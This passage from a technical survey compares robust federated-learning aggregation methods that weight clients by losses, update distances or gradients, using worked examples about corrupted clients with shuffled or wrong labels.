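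1. Before training starts, the server sends the initial model to all N clients, and each reports its loss.
2. In each round, the server picks some clients at random and sends them the current θ.
3. Each picked client first measures its loss under θ. It then trains on its own data as in FedAvg and returns its parameters θ_i together with the loss.
4. The server averages the parameters with the weights it already has, rescaled over the set S of picked clients: θ_new = Σ_{i∈S} α_i θ_i / Σ_{i∈S} α_i.
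5. The server enters the new losses in its list, keeps the last reported loss of every absent client, and recomputes all the weights.

An untrained model does about equally badly on every client's data, so weights computed from the initial losses are close to those of FedAvg. The weights of corrupted clients fall only as the model begins to learn.

An idealised calculation shows how the two steps reinforce each other. It again uses ten clients of equal size with ten balanced classes, where seven clients shuffle their labels separately, and sets λ = M. It assumes that all clients take part in every round, and that the model converges fully after each change of weights and can't memorise individual samples. If the three clean clients have total weight W, the model gives the true label a probability of W + 0.1(1 − W), and each other label 0.1(1 − W).

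| Total weight of the clean clients | Loss on a clean client | Loss on a shuffled client | Their total weight after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.99 | 2.49 | 0.61 |
| 0.61 | 0.43 | 2.97 | 0.83 |
| 0.83 | 0.16 | 3.71 | 1.00 |

The corrupted clients' weights don't drop to zero at the first update, because the cut-off is 3.04 when all ten clients are in the group. But they do fall, so the model fits the clean labels better and becomes more confident. A more confident model has a higher loss on shuffled labels, so the corrupted clients' weights fall again, and they reach zero after three updates. Real training is slower, because each round moves the model only part of the way.

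If the seven clients shared one rule for their wrong labels, the same feedback would move more weight to them at each update.

Li and colleagues point out that this kind of alternating minimisation converges to a critical point, where no small change improves the objective to first order, if the set of allowed parameters is closed and convex. That result assumes exact minimisation at each step. ARFL instead takes a few steps of stochastic gradient descent on a random subset of clients and uses some outdated losses, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply. A critical point may also be a bad solution in which the corrupted clients have the most influence on the model.

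#### Outdated losses

Collecting a loss from every client in every round would add a lot of communication. ARFL avoids this by reusing old losses, so a round needs the same exchanges as FedAvg plus one number from each selected client. It must still contact all N clients at the start, which is easy with ten hospitals but unrealistic with a billion phones.

The stored losses get older when a smaller share of clients takes part in each round. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues pick 20 of 100 clients per round, so each client takes part every five rounds on average. On FEMNIST they pick 32 of 1,039, which raises the average to about 32 rounds. Once training is under way, about 4% of the FEMNIST clients have a stored loss that is more than 100 rounds old.

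Losses fall quickly early in training, so an old loss is usually too high. A clean client can therefore drop to zero weight just because the server has not picked it recently. When the server picks it again, step 4 still uses the old weight, so the client's update has no effect in that round. The client also reports a new loss, though, which step 5 uses to restore its weight for later rounds. The server keeps picking clients with zero weight, and they keep training, so they can regain weight.

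#### Rounds in which the weights don't help

Because step 4 rescales the weights, only the ratios between the picked clients' weights matter. Suppose the server picks only two clients, both corrupted and each with a weight of 0.02. After rescaling, each has a weight of 0.5, and together they determine the new model. A small positive weight therefore protects the model only if clients with larger weights take part in the same round.

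If all the clients picked in a round have zero weight, the formula divides zero by zero. The published algorithm doesn't cover this case. With ten clients, three of them at zero, and two picked per round, it would happen in one round out of 15 on average. With 20 clients picked from 100, half of them at zero, it would practically never happen. The simplest remedy is to keep the old model for that round, although picking a new set of clients would also work.

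### Choosing λ

The cut-off lies λ/M_p above the average loss of the clients with nonzero weight. If λ = M and no client is excluded, this gap is exactly 1. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, raising the loss by 1 lowers the typical probability that the model gives the correct label by a factor of about 2.7, for example from 0.61 at a loss of 0.5 to 0.22 at a loss of 1.5.

The distance grows as the server excludes more clients, because M_p shrinks. With λ = M and clients of equal size, the distance is 2 if the server excludes half of them and 3.3 if it excludes 70%. The same λ is therefore more lenient in a badly corrupted federation, where it takes a larger gap to keep a client's weight at zero.

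Li and colleagues tested values of λ from 0.1M to 100M in an experiment with ten clients on CIFAR-10. They divided the photographs unevenly, so that clients differed in their number of samples and their mix of classes, and shuffled the labels of three clients. They trained for 1,000 rounds.

At the smallest values of λ, one clean client had all the weight, so the model learned only from that client's data and accuracy was low. Accuracy peaked at λ = M, where all seven clean clients had positive weight and the three corrupted ones had none. The corrupted clients' weights stayed at zero up to λ = 2.5M. Above that, they became positive and accuracy fell.

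The clients with shuffled labels were excluded at λ = 2.5M, so their losses must have been at least 2.5 above the average of the clients given nonzero weight. Giving all ten classes equal probability produces a loss of about 2.3, so the model did worse than guessing on the shuffled labels. Because the gap is so large, a wide range of λ would work. The range would be narrower for milder corruption, such as a client with a fifth of its labels wrong.

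At λ = M, it took 350 rounds for the weights of all three corrupted clients to reach zero. The final weights were close to those of FedAvg run on only the seven clean clients. This is about the best a client weighting could achieve here, but the corrupted clients had some influence for the first third of training.

Li and colleagues compared settings by accuracy on CIFAR-10's clean test set. In practice, a server may not have such a set, and if it did, it could use it to evaluate the clients directly. On clean FEMNIST data, ARFL had a slightly higher test loss than the other methods. Li and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased towards some clients' updates and that a larger λ would avoid this. But a larger λ also lets corrupted clients keep more weight, and whoever runs the server doesn't know whether any clients are corrupted.

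How much harm λ = M does on clean data depends on how much the clients differ. If no client is excluded, the formula becomes α_i = (m_i/M)(1 + L̄ − L_i), where L̄ is the average loss over all samples. A client whose loss is 0.1 above average gets 10% less weight than under FedAvg, which is unlikely to matter much, but a clean client whose loss is 0.8 above average gets 80% less.

### Clean clients with high losses

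A high loss can also come from clean data that are hard to learn or unlike other clients' data. Suppose nine hospitals use similar scanners and each have a loss of 0.5, while a tenth uses a different scanner and has a loss of 2.0. Each hospital holds 100 scans, and λ = M = 1,000. The tenth hospital's sum is 900 · 1.5 = 1,350, which exceeds λ, so it gets no weight even though all its labels are correct.

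Once the unusual hospital has no weight, the model no longer learns from its scans, so the hospital's loss is unlikely to fall. In FedAvg, it would have had a weight of 0.1, which might have been enough for the model to learn both kinds of scan. The server can distinguish the unusual hospital from a corrupted one only if the model keeps training on its data. A sufficiently flexible model can fit unusual but correct labels without getting worse on the other hospitals, but it can't do so with labels that contradict theirs on similar scans. ARFL stops giving the hospital weight before the server can observe this difference.

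Average accuracy may hide the harm. If the model's accuracy falls from 90% to 50% at the tenth hospital, the average over ten hospitals of equal size falls by only four points.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that ARFL treats such clients unfairly when λ is small. They consider it difficult to distinguish corrupted clients from ones that are merely different, and leave the problem to future work. Their results on FEMNIST show that ordinary differences between people's handwriting don't defeat the method, but those clients all do the same task, and most write many of the same characters.

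To test stronger differences between clients, they divided CIFAR-10 with a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of drawing random shares that sum to one. For each class, one draw sets the share of its photographs that each client receives. The lower the distribution's concentration parameter, the more of each class goes to a few clients. They shuffled the labels of 30% of the clients in every case.

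With a concentration of 10, the most even split Li and colleagues mention, accuracy rose fairly steadily and ended higher than at lower concentrations, where it fluctuated from round to round. They suggest that one model can't easily fit clean clients with very different data, so the corrupted clients don't stand out and they keep some of their weight. The closed form supports this, because when the model fits the clean clients badly, their average loss L̄_p is high, and the cut-off rises with it.

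But heterogeneous data can make FedAvg's accuracy fluctuate even when every label is correct. The experiment varied the split while keeping the corruption at 30%, and it included no runs on clean data at the same splits, so it can't show how much of the fluctuation came from poor weights.

#### Raising the weight of high-loss clients

Agnostic federated learning treats the same clients in the opposite way. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, argue that ordinary training can be biased towards some clients. They want one model that does well on any mixture of the clients' distributions, including mixtures dominated by a client that the average neglects. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) gives the problem as

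minimise over θ the maximum over α of Σ_i α_i L_i(θ)

where L_i stands for the expected loss on client i's distribution. The weighted sum is the one in ARFL, but the weights maximise it instead of minimising it, and there is no spreading penalty. For a fixed model, all the weight goes to the client with the highest loss. In the five-client example, that is the client with a loss of 2.0, which ARFL excludes at λ = 500.

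Fairness requires training on the client with the highest loss if its data is unusual but correct, but doing so makes the model useless if the client's labels are shuffled. The lowest expected loss on labels shuffled among ten balanced classes is 2.30, and a model reaches it only by giving every class the same probability for every input. That model also has a loss of 2.30 on every clean client, so it minimises the worst loss. One shuffled client is enough to make this model the solution, however many clean clients there are.

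Li and colleagues describe robustness and fairness as competing aims. Which aim should take priority for a particular client depends on why its loss is high, and that can't be determined from the losses alone.

#### Letting difficult data in later

ARFL resembles self-paced learning, which Kumar, Packer and Koller introduced in 2010 for training on a single dataset. Both methods alternate between fitting a model and choosing what it trains on. In each step, self-paced learning uses only the samples whose loss is below a threshold, which rises until all the samples are included. The idea is that a model learns difficult examples better after it has learned the easy ones.

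ARFL applies the selection to whole clients, gives them graded weights instead of simply including or excluding them, and keeps λ fixed. Raising λ during training would give the hospital with the unusual scanner another chance to contribute after the model had learned from the other nine. But it would give corrupted clients the same chance, and the original form of self-paced learning has no step to keep them out.

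### When the network memorises the wrong labels

A corrupted client's loss doesn't always stay high, because a large neural network can memorise the client's wrong labels if it trains for long enough. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *FedRG*, make this objection to methods that treat samples with small losses as clean. Such methods keep wrong labels once the network has memorised them, and may discard correct samples that are hard to learn.

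They add that the problem is worse with heterogeneous data. If a client has thousands of samples of one class and a handful of another, training favours the common class, and samples of the rare class have high losses even when their labels are correct. A high loss can therefore come from a wrong label, a rare class or an unfamiliar kind of input.

Wen and colleagues tested these claims on CIFAR-10, split very unevenly among ten clients (Dirichlet concentration 0.1). They set the noise level to 40% at every client and used both symmetric noise and pair noise, in which each class is mainly confused with one other class. The noise is global if all clients share one rule for changing labels, and local if each client's labels change only to classes that the client holds.

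FedCorr, FedNoRo and FedClean all use losses to find noisy samples or clients. FedRG learns to group the images without using their labels, then checks whether each label fits its group. It also trains with symmetric cross-entropy, a loss function that wrong labels affect less. The comparison in the FedRG paper includes symmetric cross-entropy on its own too.

| Accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, local | Symmetric, global | Pair, local | Pair, global |
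|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 34.2 | 42.6 | 44.4 | 43.9 |
| FedCorr | 39.2 | 35.8 | 40.4 | 36.8 |
| FedNoRo | 43.4 | 40.1 | 46.7 | 43.7 |
| FedClean | 45.8 | 39.9 | 47.8 | 41.7 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 55.0 | 59.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 |
| FedRG | 60.0 | 63.3 | 61.5 | 64.9 |

With global noise, all three loss-based methods were less accurate than FedAvg with no defence. With local noise, they usually helped, but less than FedRG did. Under symmetric noise, most of FedRG's lead over FedAvg could come from its changed loss function, which does nearly as well without any search for wrong labels. Under pair noise, the loss function doesn't explain most of the lead, so the grouping of images or another part of FedRG must contribute more.

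The experiment is evidence that losses are a poor sign of clean labels when data is very heterogeneous. Wen and colleagues didn't test ARFL, however, and every client had the same level of noise, so a method that weights whole clients would have had little basis for favouring some over others.

ARFL has some protection against memorisation because a client measures its loss before local training. On FEMNIST, clients make 20 passes over their data in each round, and a loss measured after those passes would partly show how well the client had memorised its own labels. The loss under the shared model reflects only the memorisation that remains after the client's model is averaged with others. FedASL is more exposed to memorisation because its clients report the loss from local training.

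The shared model can still memorise wrong labels over many rounds, particularly if there are few clients and the network is large. Suppose the losses in the five-client example eventually fall to 0.02 on each of the four clean clients and 0.10 on the corrupted one. With λ = 500, the corrupted client then has a weight of 0.19, almost the same as in FedAvg, even though its labels haven't changed.

Whether this happens depends on which comes first, exclusion or memorisation. Once a client's weight reaches zero, the shared model can't go on memorising its labels. In the ten-client experiment, exclusion took 350 rounds with a small network of three convolutional layers. A larger network might have fitted the shuffled labels by then, leaving the losses too close together for λ = M to separate.

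Each client could instead set aside some samples that it never trains on and report its loss on those. Memorising shuffled training labels doesn't help a model predict other shuffled labels, so the corrupted client's loss would stay high. However, this leaves less data for training and makes the loss noisier, since a client with 100 samples that sets aside 20 would have its weight decided by those 20. It can also fail when a client's labels are wrong in a consistent way, as when a faulty script swaps two diagnoses. The model can then learn the wrong rule from the training samples and apply it to the ones set aside, so the loss falls on both.

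## Setting the weights from how far each update lies from the rest

The server can't check a loss that a client reports, even one measured on set-aside samples, but it can compare the clients' updates without any extra report. If most clients are clean and hold similar data, their updates should lie close together, which makes an update far from the others suspect. Methods built on this idea estimate a centre of the updates, weight each update by its closeness to that centre, recompute the centre with those weights, and repeat.

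### The geometric median

The best-known centre of this kind is the geometric median, the point z that minimises

Σ_i (m_i/M) ‖z − θ_i‖

where ‖z − θ_i‖ is the straight-line distance from z to client i's parameters. The FedAvg mean minimises the same sum with squared distances, so an update pulls on it harder the further away it lies. On the geometric median, an update pulls with strength m_i/M at any distance. For a single parameter it is the ordinary median, weighted by samples.

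There is no general formula for z, but setting the slope of the sum to zero shows that z must be a weighted average of the updates, with weights proportional to (m_i/M)/‖z − θ_i‖. Those weights depend on z, so Weiszfeld's algorithm alternates between computing the weights and computing the average. Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, use a smoothed version of it in their method, robust federated aggregation (RFA):

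β_i = (m_i/M) / max(ν, ‖z − θ_i‖), then z_new = Σ_i β_i θ_i / Σ_i β_i

The client weight α_i is β_i divided by the sum of all the β's. The small constant ν, set to 10⁻⁶ in the experiments, prevents division by zero when z equals one of the updates.

Suppose five clients with equally many samples send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 10 for a model's only parameter. Their mean is 2.8, and their distances from it are 1.9, 1.8, 1.8, 1.7 and 7.2. Starting from the mean, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

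| Step | Centre before | Weight of the update 10 | Centre after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.80 | 5.9% | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.53 | 1.5% | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.15 | 0.3% | 1.07 |

The exact median is 1.0. Pillutla and colleagues found that three to five steps give a good approximation, and they use three.

Three steps aren't always enough if an outlier is extremely far away. With one such outlier among five clients, three steps from the mean leave the centre about 0.4% of the way from the clean updates to the outlier, so if the last client sent 1,000 instead of 10, the result would be 4.9. A better starting point, such as the previous global model, solves this. If that model had the value 0.5, a single step from it would give 1.11.

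The exact median is robust as long as the corrupted clients' share of the total weight, ρ, is below one half. Take any reference point, such as the best model, and let D be the largest distance from it to a clean update. The median then lies within

2(1 − ρ)/(1 − 2ρ) · D

of that point. The factor is 2.7 at ρ = 0.2, 6 at ρ = 0.4 and 51 at ρ = 0.49. RFA doesn't need to know ρ. However, ρ counts samples rather than clients, so one corrupted hospital with more than half the samples determines the result by itself. Li and colleagues object that the classical robust rules, RFA's included, rely on clients having similar distributions and similar amounts of data.

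The proof that RFA's training converges applies to fewer cases than the bound on the median. It covers least-squares regression with clients that all draw from one distribution. It also requires the corrupted share to stay below one half in every round, even though the server picks clients at random. In an example from Pillutla and colleagues, with a quarter of all clients corrupted and 3.3 million rounds, meeting this requirement takes about 700 clients per round.

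### Running on top of secure aggregation

A server that sees individual updates can infer something about the data behind them. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that prevents this by letting the server learn only a weighted average of the updates. Krum and the coordinate-wise median can't run on that average alone, because they compare individual updates. RFA can, because each client computes its own distance:

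1. The server sends the current centre z to the clients in the round.
2. Client i computes β_i from the distance between z and its own θ_i.
3. Secure aggregation returns Σ_i β_i θ_i / Σ_i β_i, without revealing any single β_i or θ_i, and this becomes the new centre.

With three repetitions, a round needs three times the communication of FedAvg, but the clients train only once.

Corrupted clients also compute their own weights, so the client that sent 10 could report a β_i that corresponds to a distance of 0.001 instead of 7.2 and receive 99.8% of the weight. RFA therefore tolerates arbitrarily bad parameters from corrupted clients but assumes that they calculate β_i correctly and don't change θ_i between repetitions. Pillutla and colleagues exclude fully Byzantine clients because, they say, robustness against them is provably impossible with secure averages alone, though secure hardware on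 the clients might make it possible. Like ARFL, RFA is suited to clients that have bad data but run the algorithm correctly.

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe protocols that they say combine naturally with secure aggregation. In one design, the server randomly assigns clients to buckets, averages the updates within each bucket, and applies a robust rule to the averages. If secure aggregation computes those averages, the server never sees an individual update and no client sets its own weight.

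Larger buckets hide each client's update better, but more of them contain a corrupted client. With 20 of 100 clients corrupted, about 36% of buckets of two contain at least one corrupted client. For buckets of five, the share is about 68%, which is too high for any rule that needs a majority of clean buckets. With only five of the 100 clients corrupted, 23% of buckets of five are affected.

Egger and Bitar (2025) note in *Private Aggregation for Byzantine-Resilient Heterogeneous Federated Learning* that earlier schemes for private and robust aggregation were designed for clients with similar data and fail when the clients' data differ.

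### Weights from residuals

RFA uses one distance for the whole model. Fu, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Attack-Resistant Federated Learning with Residual-based Reweighting*, look at each parameter separately and then combine the evidence into one weight per client. For each parameter, the server takes these steps:

1. It sorts the clients' values and plots them against their ranks, 1 to N.
2. It fits a straight line by repeated medians. The slope is found by taking, for each client, the median slope of the lines to all other clients, and then the median of those N numbers. The intercept is found in the same way.
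3. It measures each client's residual r_i, the vertical distance from the line, and scales it: e_i = r_i / (1.48 · median|r| · (1 + 5/(N − 1))).
4. It gives the client a confidence of min(1, c √(1 − h_i) / |e_i|), where c = 2√(2/N) and h_i is a correction that depends on the client's rank.
5. If the confidence is at most a threshold δ, it sets the confidence to zero and replaces the client's value with the value on the line.

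A client's weight is proportional to the sum of its confidences over all parameters, with each confidence multiplied by the standard deviation of all clients' confidences for that parameter. Without this multiplier, a client that trained honestly and then changed only a tenth of its parameters to huge values would keep about 90% of its confidence. The clients' confidences vary most for the altered parameters, so the multiplier makes those parameters count more.

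In the five-update example, the fitted line is 0.775 + 0.083 · rank. All four clean clients have full confidence, and the outlier's confidence is about 0.015. Fu and colleagues use δ = 0.01 in their main test on handwritten digits. The outlier's confidence is just above that threshold, so its update is not replaced, and the weighted average is 1.03. A larger δ would exclude the outlier, but it would also exclude a larger number of honest clients when their data differ.

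Fu and colleagues tested the method with up to four attackers among ten clients. On Amazon book reviews, the attackers swapped all positive and negative labels and trained for five extra passes. With four attackers, FedAvg's accuracy was 9.8%, worse than guessing, because the corrupted updates, probably made larger by the extra passes, outweighed those of the six clean clients. Residual weights reached 91.4%, barely above the coordinate-wise median's 91.2%. On CIFAR-10, where four attackers labelled cats as dogs, residual weights reached 85.8% and the median 82.0%. With two attackers, the median was slightly better. The method's error bound assumes a model with one parameter and clients that draw from the same distribution.

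### Learning the centre and the weights together

In RFA, the weights follow from the geometric median. The auto-weighted geometric median (AutoGM), by Li, Ngai and Voigt, three of the four people who proposed ARFL, instead treats the weights as unknowns of their own. *An Experimental Study of Byzantine-Robust Aggregation Schemes in Federated Learning* (2023) gives its objective as

minimise Σ_i α_i ‖z − θ_i‖ + (λ/2) Σ_i α_i² over both z and α, with α_i ≥ 0 and Σ_i α_i = 1

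This is ARFL's weighting problem with distances in place of losses, except that the penalty pulls the weights towards equality rather than towards m_i/M. For a fixed centre, the solution therefore has the same form, α_i = (η − ‖z − θ_i‖)/λ, with negative values set to zero. For fixed weights, the best centre is a weighted geometric median. AutoGM alternates between these two steps.

In the five-update example, with λ = 2 and the mean of 2.8 as the starting centre, the cut-off distance η is 2.3. The four clean clients get weights of 0.20, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.30, and the outlier gets zero. The weighted median of the remaining updates is 1.0, and the outlier's weight stays at zero. Any λ above 0.4 and up to 21.6 gives positive weight to exactly these four clients in the first step.

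The starting point matters more than in RFA. Finding the geometric median is a convex problem that generally has one solution, but the joint problem over centre and weights can have several. If the alternation started at 10, the outlier would have a distance of zero, while the nearest clean update would be 8.9 away. For any λ up to 8.9, all the weight would go to the outlier and stay there. The objective there is much worse than at the good solution (1.0 against 0.30 for λ = 2), but updating only the centre or only the weights can't move away from it.

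### Weights that minimise the largest variance

Distance becomes a weak signal of corruption when a model has many parameters. Suppose clean updates have independent noise of variance 1 in each of 10,000 parameters, so each lies about √10,000 = 100 from their average. A fifth of the clients are corrupted, and their updates have the same noise plus a common shift of 10 in one direction. These updates lie about √10,100 = 100.5 from the clean average, so Weiszfeld's algorithm gives them almost the same weight as clean updates. The corruption therefore moves the geometric median almost as far as the mean, which moves by 0.2 · 10 = 2.

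The shift is easy to see in the direction where it occurs. The updates' variance in that direction is 1 + 0.2 · 0.8 · 10² = 17, while it is 1 in every direction at right angles to it. A method from robust statistics uses this by choosing the weights that minimise the largest variance in any direction. Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, study it for general data points. With client updates as the points, the problem is

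minimise over α the maximum over v of Σ_i α_i (v · (θ_i − θ̄))², with 0 ≤ α_i ≤ 1/(N − k) and Σ_i α_i = 1

Here v is any vector of length 1, θ̄ = Σ_i α_i θ_i is the weighted mean, and k is the number of clients that the weights can leave out. The cap on each weight is the same kind that FedLAW uses. Without it, all the weight could go to one client, and the variance would be zero. In the five-update example with k = 1, the best weights are 0.25 for each clean client and zero for the outlier, which reduces the variance from 12.96 to 0.005.

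A small variance in every direction guarantees a good mean for a simple reason. Suppose corrupted clients keep a share ε of the weight, and their average lies a distance D from the clean clients' average. They shift the weighted mean by εD, but they also create a variance of at least ε(1 − ε)D² in that direction. If the weights keep the variance below σ², the shift is at most

σ √(ε/(1 − ε))

For ε = 0.2 this is σ/2, regardless of the number of parameters in the model. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues point out that the coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean and geometric median can all have errors of at least order σ√(εd), where d is the number of parameters.

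The server can find suitable weights iteratively:

1. It starts with equal weights and computes the weighted mean.
2. It finds the direction v with the largest variance, which is the top eigenvector of the weighted covariance matrix.
3. It gives each client the score (v · (θ_i − θ̄))² and reduces the weights of clients with high scores by the largest factors.
4. It moves the weights to the nearest ones that respect the cap, and returns to the mean.

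*Robust and Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation Made Simple, via Regret Minimization* (2020) uses multiplicative updates of this kind. Oliveira and colleagues prove that this procedure and three related ones work when k/N is below one third, and observed the same threshold in experiments. When k/N is one third or more, procedures that follow the slope of the objective can stop arbitrarily far from the best weights. Filtering, an older method of which reweighting is a softer version, has a breakdown point of one half in the comparison by Zhu and colleagues.

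The guarantee requires k to exceed the number of corrupted clients by a margin that depends on the allowed probability of failure. With 20 of 100 clients corrupted, a 5% failure probability and a proportional margin of 10%, k is 27, which is below the limit of one third of the clients. With 30 corrupted, k is 38 and the guarantee no longer applies. It never applies to ten clients if any are corrupted, because k is then at least four.

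Having few clients causes another difficulty, because when there are fewer clients than parameters, chance alone creates directions of large variance. For independent noise of variance 1, the largest variance in any direction is about (1 + √(d/N))², which is roughly 10,200 for a million parameters and 100 clients. A shared shift that raises the variance from 1 to 17 is undetectable against that. The average of 100 clean updates would also be off by about 100, so a shift of 2 is small in any single round. But the noise partly cancels over many rounds, and a shared shift can accumulate.

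### What the methods assume and cost

| Method | Corrupted share | Must the server know the number? | Cost per round beyond FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|
| RFA | Below 1/2 of the weight | No | Two more secure averages, so three times the communication |
| Residual weights | Tested up to 4 of 10 clients | No | A comparison of every pair of clients for each parameter |
| AutoGM | Below 1/2 of the weight, for the centre step only | No, but it needs λ | Several geometric medians |
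| Capped weights | Below 1/3, including the margin | Yes, at least an upper limit | One top eigenvector per step |

With 100 clients, computing the residual weights directly requires comparing 4,950 pairs of clients for every parameter. The capped weights may take even more computation without a faster solver. Zhu and colleagues report that the number of operations for a related version grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters, but that faster solvers reduce it to roughly N · d, about the same as for a coordinate-wise median.

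Computing the residual weights or the capped weights requires individual updates, or at least bucket averages. AutoGM sets its cut-off from all the distances, so a private version would have to reveal one number per client or compute the cut-off cryptographically.

*Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) treats a wrong setting for the number of corrupted clients as harmful. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) avoids having to set this number by giving each client an unknown probability of being honest. Its centre is the value that makes the received updates most likely after averaging over those probabilities.

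### When clean updates are far apart

All these methods treat closeness to other updates as a sign of good data, but this sign is less reliable when clean data differ between clients. Suppose ten hospitals with clean data have the same number of patients, and for one parameter seven send 0 and three send 1 because their patients differ. The mean is 0.3, but the geometric median is 0, so the three hospitals have no influence on this parameter. Capped weights with k = 3 give the same result, because dropping those three hospitals reduces the variance to zero.

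*Byzantine-Robust Variance-Reduced Federated Learning over Distributed Non-i.i.d. Data* (2020) separates the spread among updates into random sampling noise within a client's data and differences between clients. When some clients are Byzantine, a large spread from either source can put the geometric median far from the clean average. A client can reduce the sampling noise by computing gradients on more samples, but this doesn't remove real differences between clients. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that if clean updates form several clusters, the geometric median may fall between them and match no client's direction, which slows training.

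### When wrong labels produce ordinary updates

A client with mislabelled data doesn't always send an unusual update. For example, suppose an untrained softmax-regression model gives each of ten digits a probability of 0.1, and the average images of the ten digits are at right angles to one another and have length 1. One client holds all ten digits equally often but with shuffled labels. Its average gradient is zero, because its shuffled labels match the model's equal probabilities on average. Another client holds only correctly labelled images of a single digit.

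The average gradient on clean, balanced data has length 0.3, so the client with shuffled labels lies 0.3 away from it. The clean single-digit client lies 0.9 away. With distances measured from that average, Weiszfeld's formula gives the client with shuffled labels three times the weight of the clean one.

The order reverses as the model learns. Once it predicts the correct digits confidently, the clean clients' gradients, including the single-digit client's, are close to zero, while the shuffled client's gradient has length 0.3. Distances are therefore better evidence late in training, at least if the model can fit all the clean clients. Using distances early can give the wrong client more weight, which is worse than failing to separate the clients, as early losses do.

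Pillutla and colleagues' experiments also suggest that RFA's advantage depends on how unusual the corrupted updates are. In one test, corrupted clients trained honestly on inverted images or reversed text. RFA was more robust than FedAvg with a linear model, but the two performed similarly with neural networks. In another test, corrupted clients sent parameters chosen to reverse the sign of the average. FedAvg diverged in nearly every setting, but RFA still converged. A client can keep its weight by deliberately sending updates close to the centre instead.

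## Learning the weights from losses and gradients together

A client can report an ordinary loss and still send a harmful update, and a clean client with unusual data can send an update far from all the others. FedLAW, which Parsa and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, therefore uses losses and gradients together. It is meant for a moderate number of long-lived clients, such as hospitals or banks, that all take part in every round. (An unrelated method from 2023 is also called FedLAW.)

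### The allowed weights

FedLAW minimises the weighted loss Σ_i α_i L_i(θ) over both the model and the weights, as ARFL does, but it has no spreading penalty. Instead, the weights must satisfy

Σ_i α_i = 1, 0 ≤ α_i ≤ t, and at most s of the α_i are non-zero

The cap t spreads the weight across clients. The server sets the limit s in advance, so it must exclude at least N − s clients, even if all of them are clean. In ARFL, the number of excluded clients depends on the losses.

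Since s weights of at most t must add up to one, the conditions can hold only if st ≥ 1. With ten clients and s = 6, the smallest possible cap is 1/6, which makes all six weights equal. A cap of 0.25 allows unequal weights, such as 0.25, 0.25, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and lets the server drop up to two more clients.

### Scoring weights by the step they produce

ARFL holds the model fixed while it computes the weights. FedLAW takes into account that the weights determine the next model. Let g_i be the gradient that client i sends and γ the step size. The weights α lead to the model θ − γ Σ_j α_j g_j, so FedLAW looks for the allowed weights that minimise

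Σ_i α_i L_i(θ − γ Σ_j α_j g_j)

A group of clients gets a low value if a step along its average gradient reduces the losses of that same group. For a small step, the objective is approximately

Σ_i α_i L_i(θ) − γ ‖Σ_i α_i g_i‖²

Among groups with equal losses, the best one is therefore the one with the longest average gradient. Gradients that point the same way add up, while opposing gradients cancel. The same expression can also be written as

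Σ_i α_i (L_i(θ) − γ‖g_i‖²) + (γ/2) Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j ‖g_i − g_j‖²

The double sum measures how much the clients' gradients disagree, the kind of evidence distance-based methods use. But because of the term −γ‖g_i‖², a client can improve its standing just by sending a longer gradient. Parsa and colleagues therefore have the server clip gradients, shortening any that exceed a set length.

The clients whose gradients agree most aren't always the clean ones. Suppose ten clients have equal losses and gradients of length 1, and the server gives equal weight to six of them and none to the rest. Six clients are clean, but their data differ so much that their gradients are all at right angles to each other. The other four are corrupted and all send the same gradient, which is at right angles to the clean ones. The squared length of the average gradient is 6/36 = 0.17 for the six clean clients, but (4²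 + 2)/36 = 0.50 for the four corrupted clients and two clean ones, so the objective is lower for the second group.

### One round

Finding the best weights exactly would be hard, because the objective isn't convex and neither is the set of allowed weights. FedLAW instead takes one step towards better weights in each round:

1. The server sends θ to all clients, and each client returns its gradient g_i.
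2. The server uses the old weights to form a trial model, θ′ = θ − γ Σ_i α_i g_i, and sends it to the clients.
3. Each client returns its loss L_i(θ′) and its gradient g′_i at the trial model.
4. The server gives each client the score h_i = α_i + βγ g_i · ḡ′ − β L_i(θ′), where ḡ′ = Σ_j α_j g′_j and β is the step size for the weights.
5. It keeps the s clients with the highest scores and sets the other weights to zero. It then shifts the remaining scores by a common amount and cuts them off at 0 and t, choosing the shift so that they sum to one.
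6. It returns to the original θ and applies the new weights to the first gradients: θ_new = θ − γ Σ_i α_i g_i.

The score follows from the slope of the objective. A small increase in α_i adds more of client i's loss to the sum, at the rate L_i(θ′). It also moves the trial model further along −g_i, which changes the weighted loss at the rate −γ g_i · ḡ′. The quantity γ g_i · ḡ′ is the client's alignment. If client i's first gradient points in the same direction as the weighted average of the second gradients, following it further would still reduce the group's loss, and the client's score rises.

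Step 5 finds the allowed weights closest to the scores. Parsa and colleagues prove that keeping the s highest scores and then applying the cap gives the exact answer, even though the set of allowed weights isn't convex.

### Four clients, one with a reversed gradient

Suppose the model has one parameter, θ, and client i has the loss ½(θ − c_i)², so c_i is the best value of θ for that client's data. Clients 1, 2 and 3 are clean, with c = 2.0, 2.2 and 1.8. Client 4 has the same data as Client 1 and reports its loss correctly, but reverses the sign of its gradient.

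Training starts at θ = 0 with equal weights, γ = 0.5 and β = 0.1. The average of the four gradients is −1, so the trial model is 0.5. The clients' gradients at the trial model average −0.75.

| Client | First gradient | Loss at the trial model | Alignment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.0 | 1.125 | 0.750 | 0.213 |
| 2 | −2.2 | 1.445 | 0.825 | 0.188 |
| 3 | −1.8 | 0.845 | 0.675 | 0.233 |
| 4, reversed | +2.0 | 1.125 | −0.750 | 0.063 |

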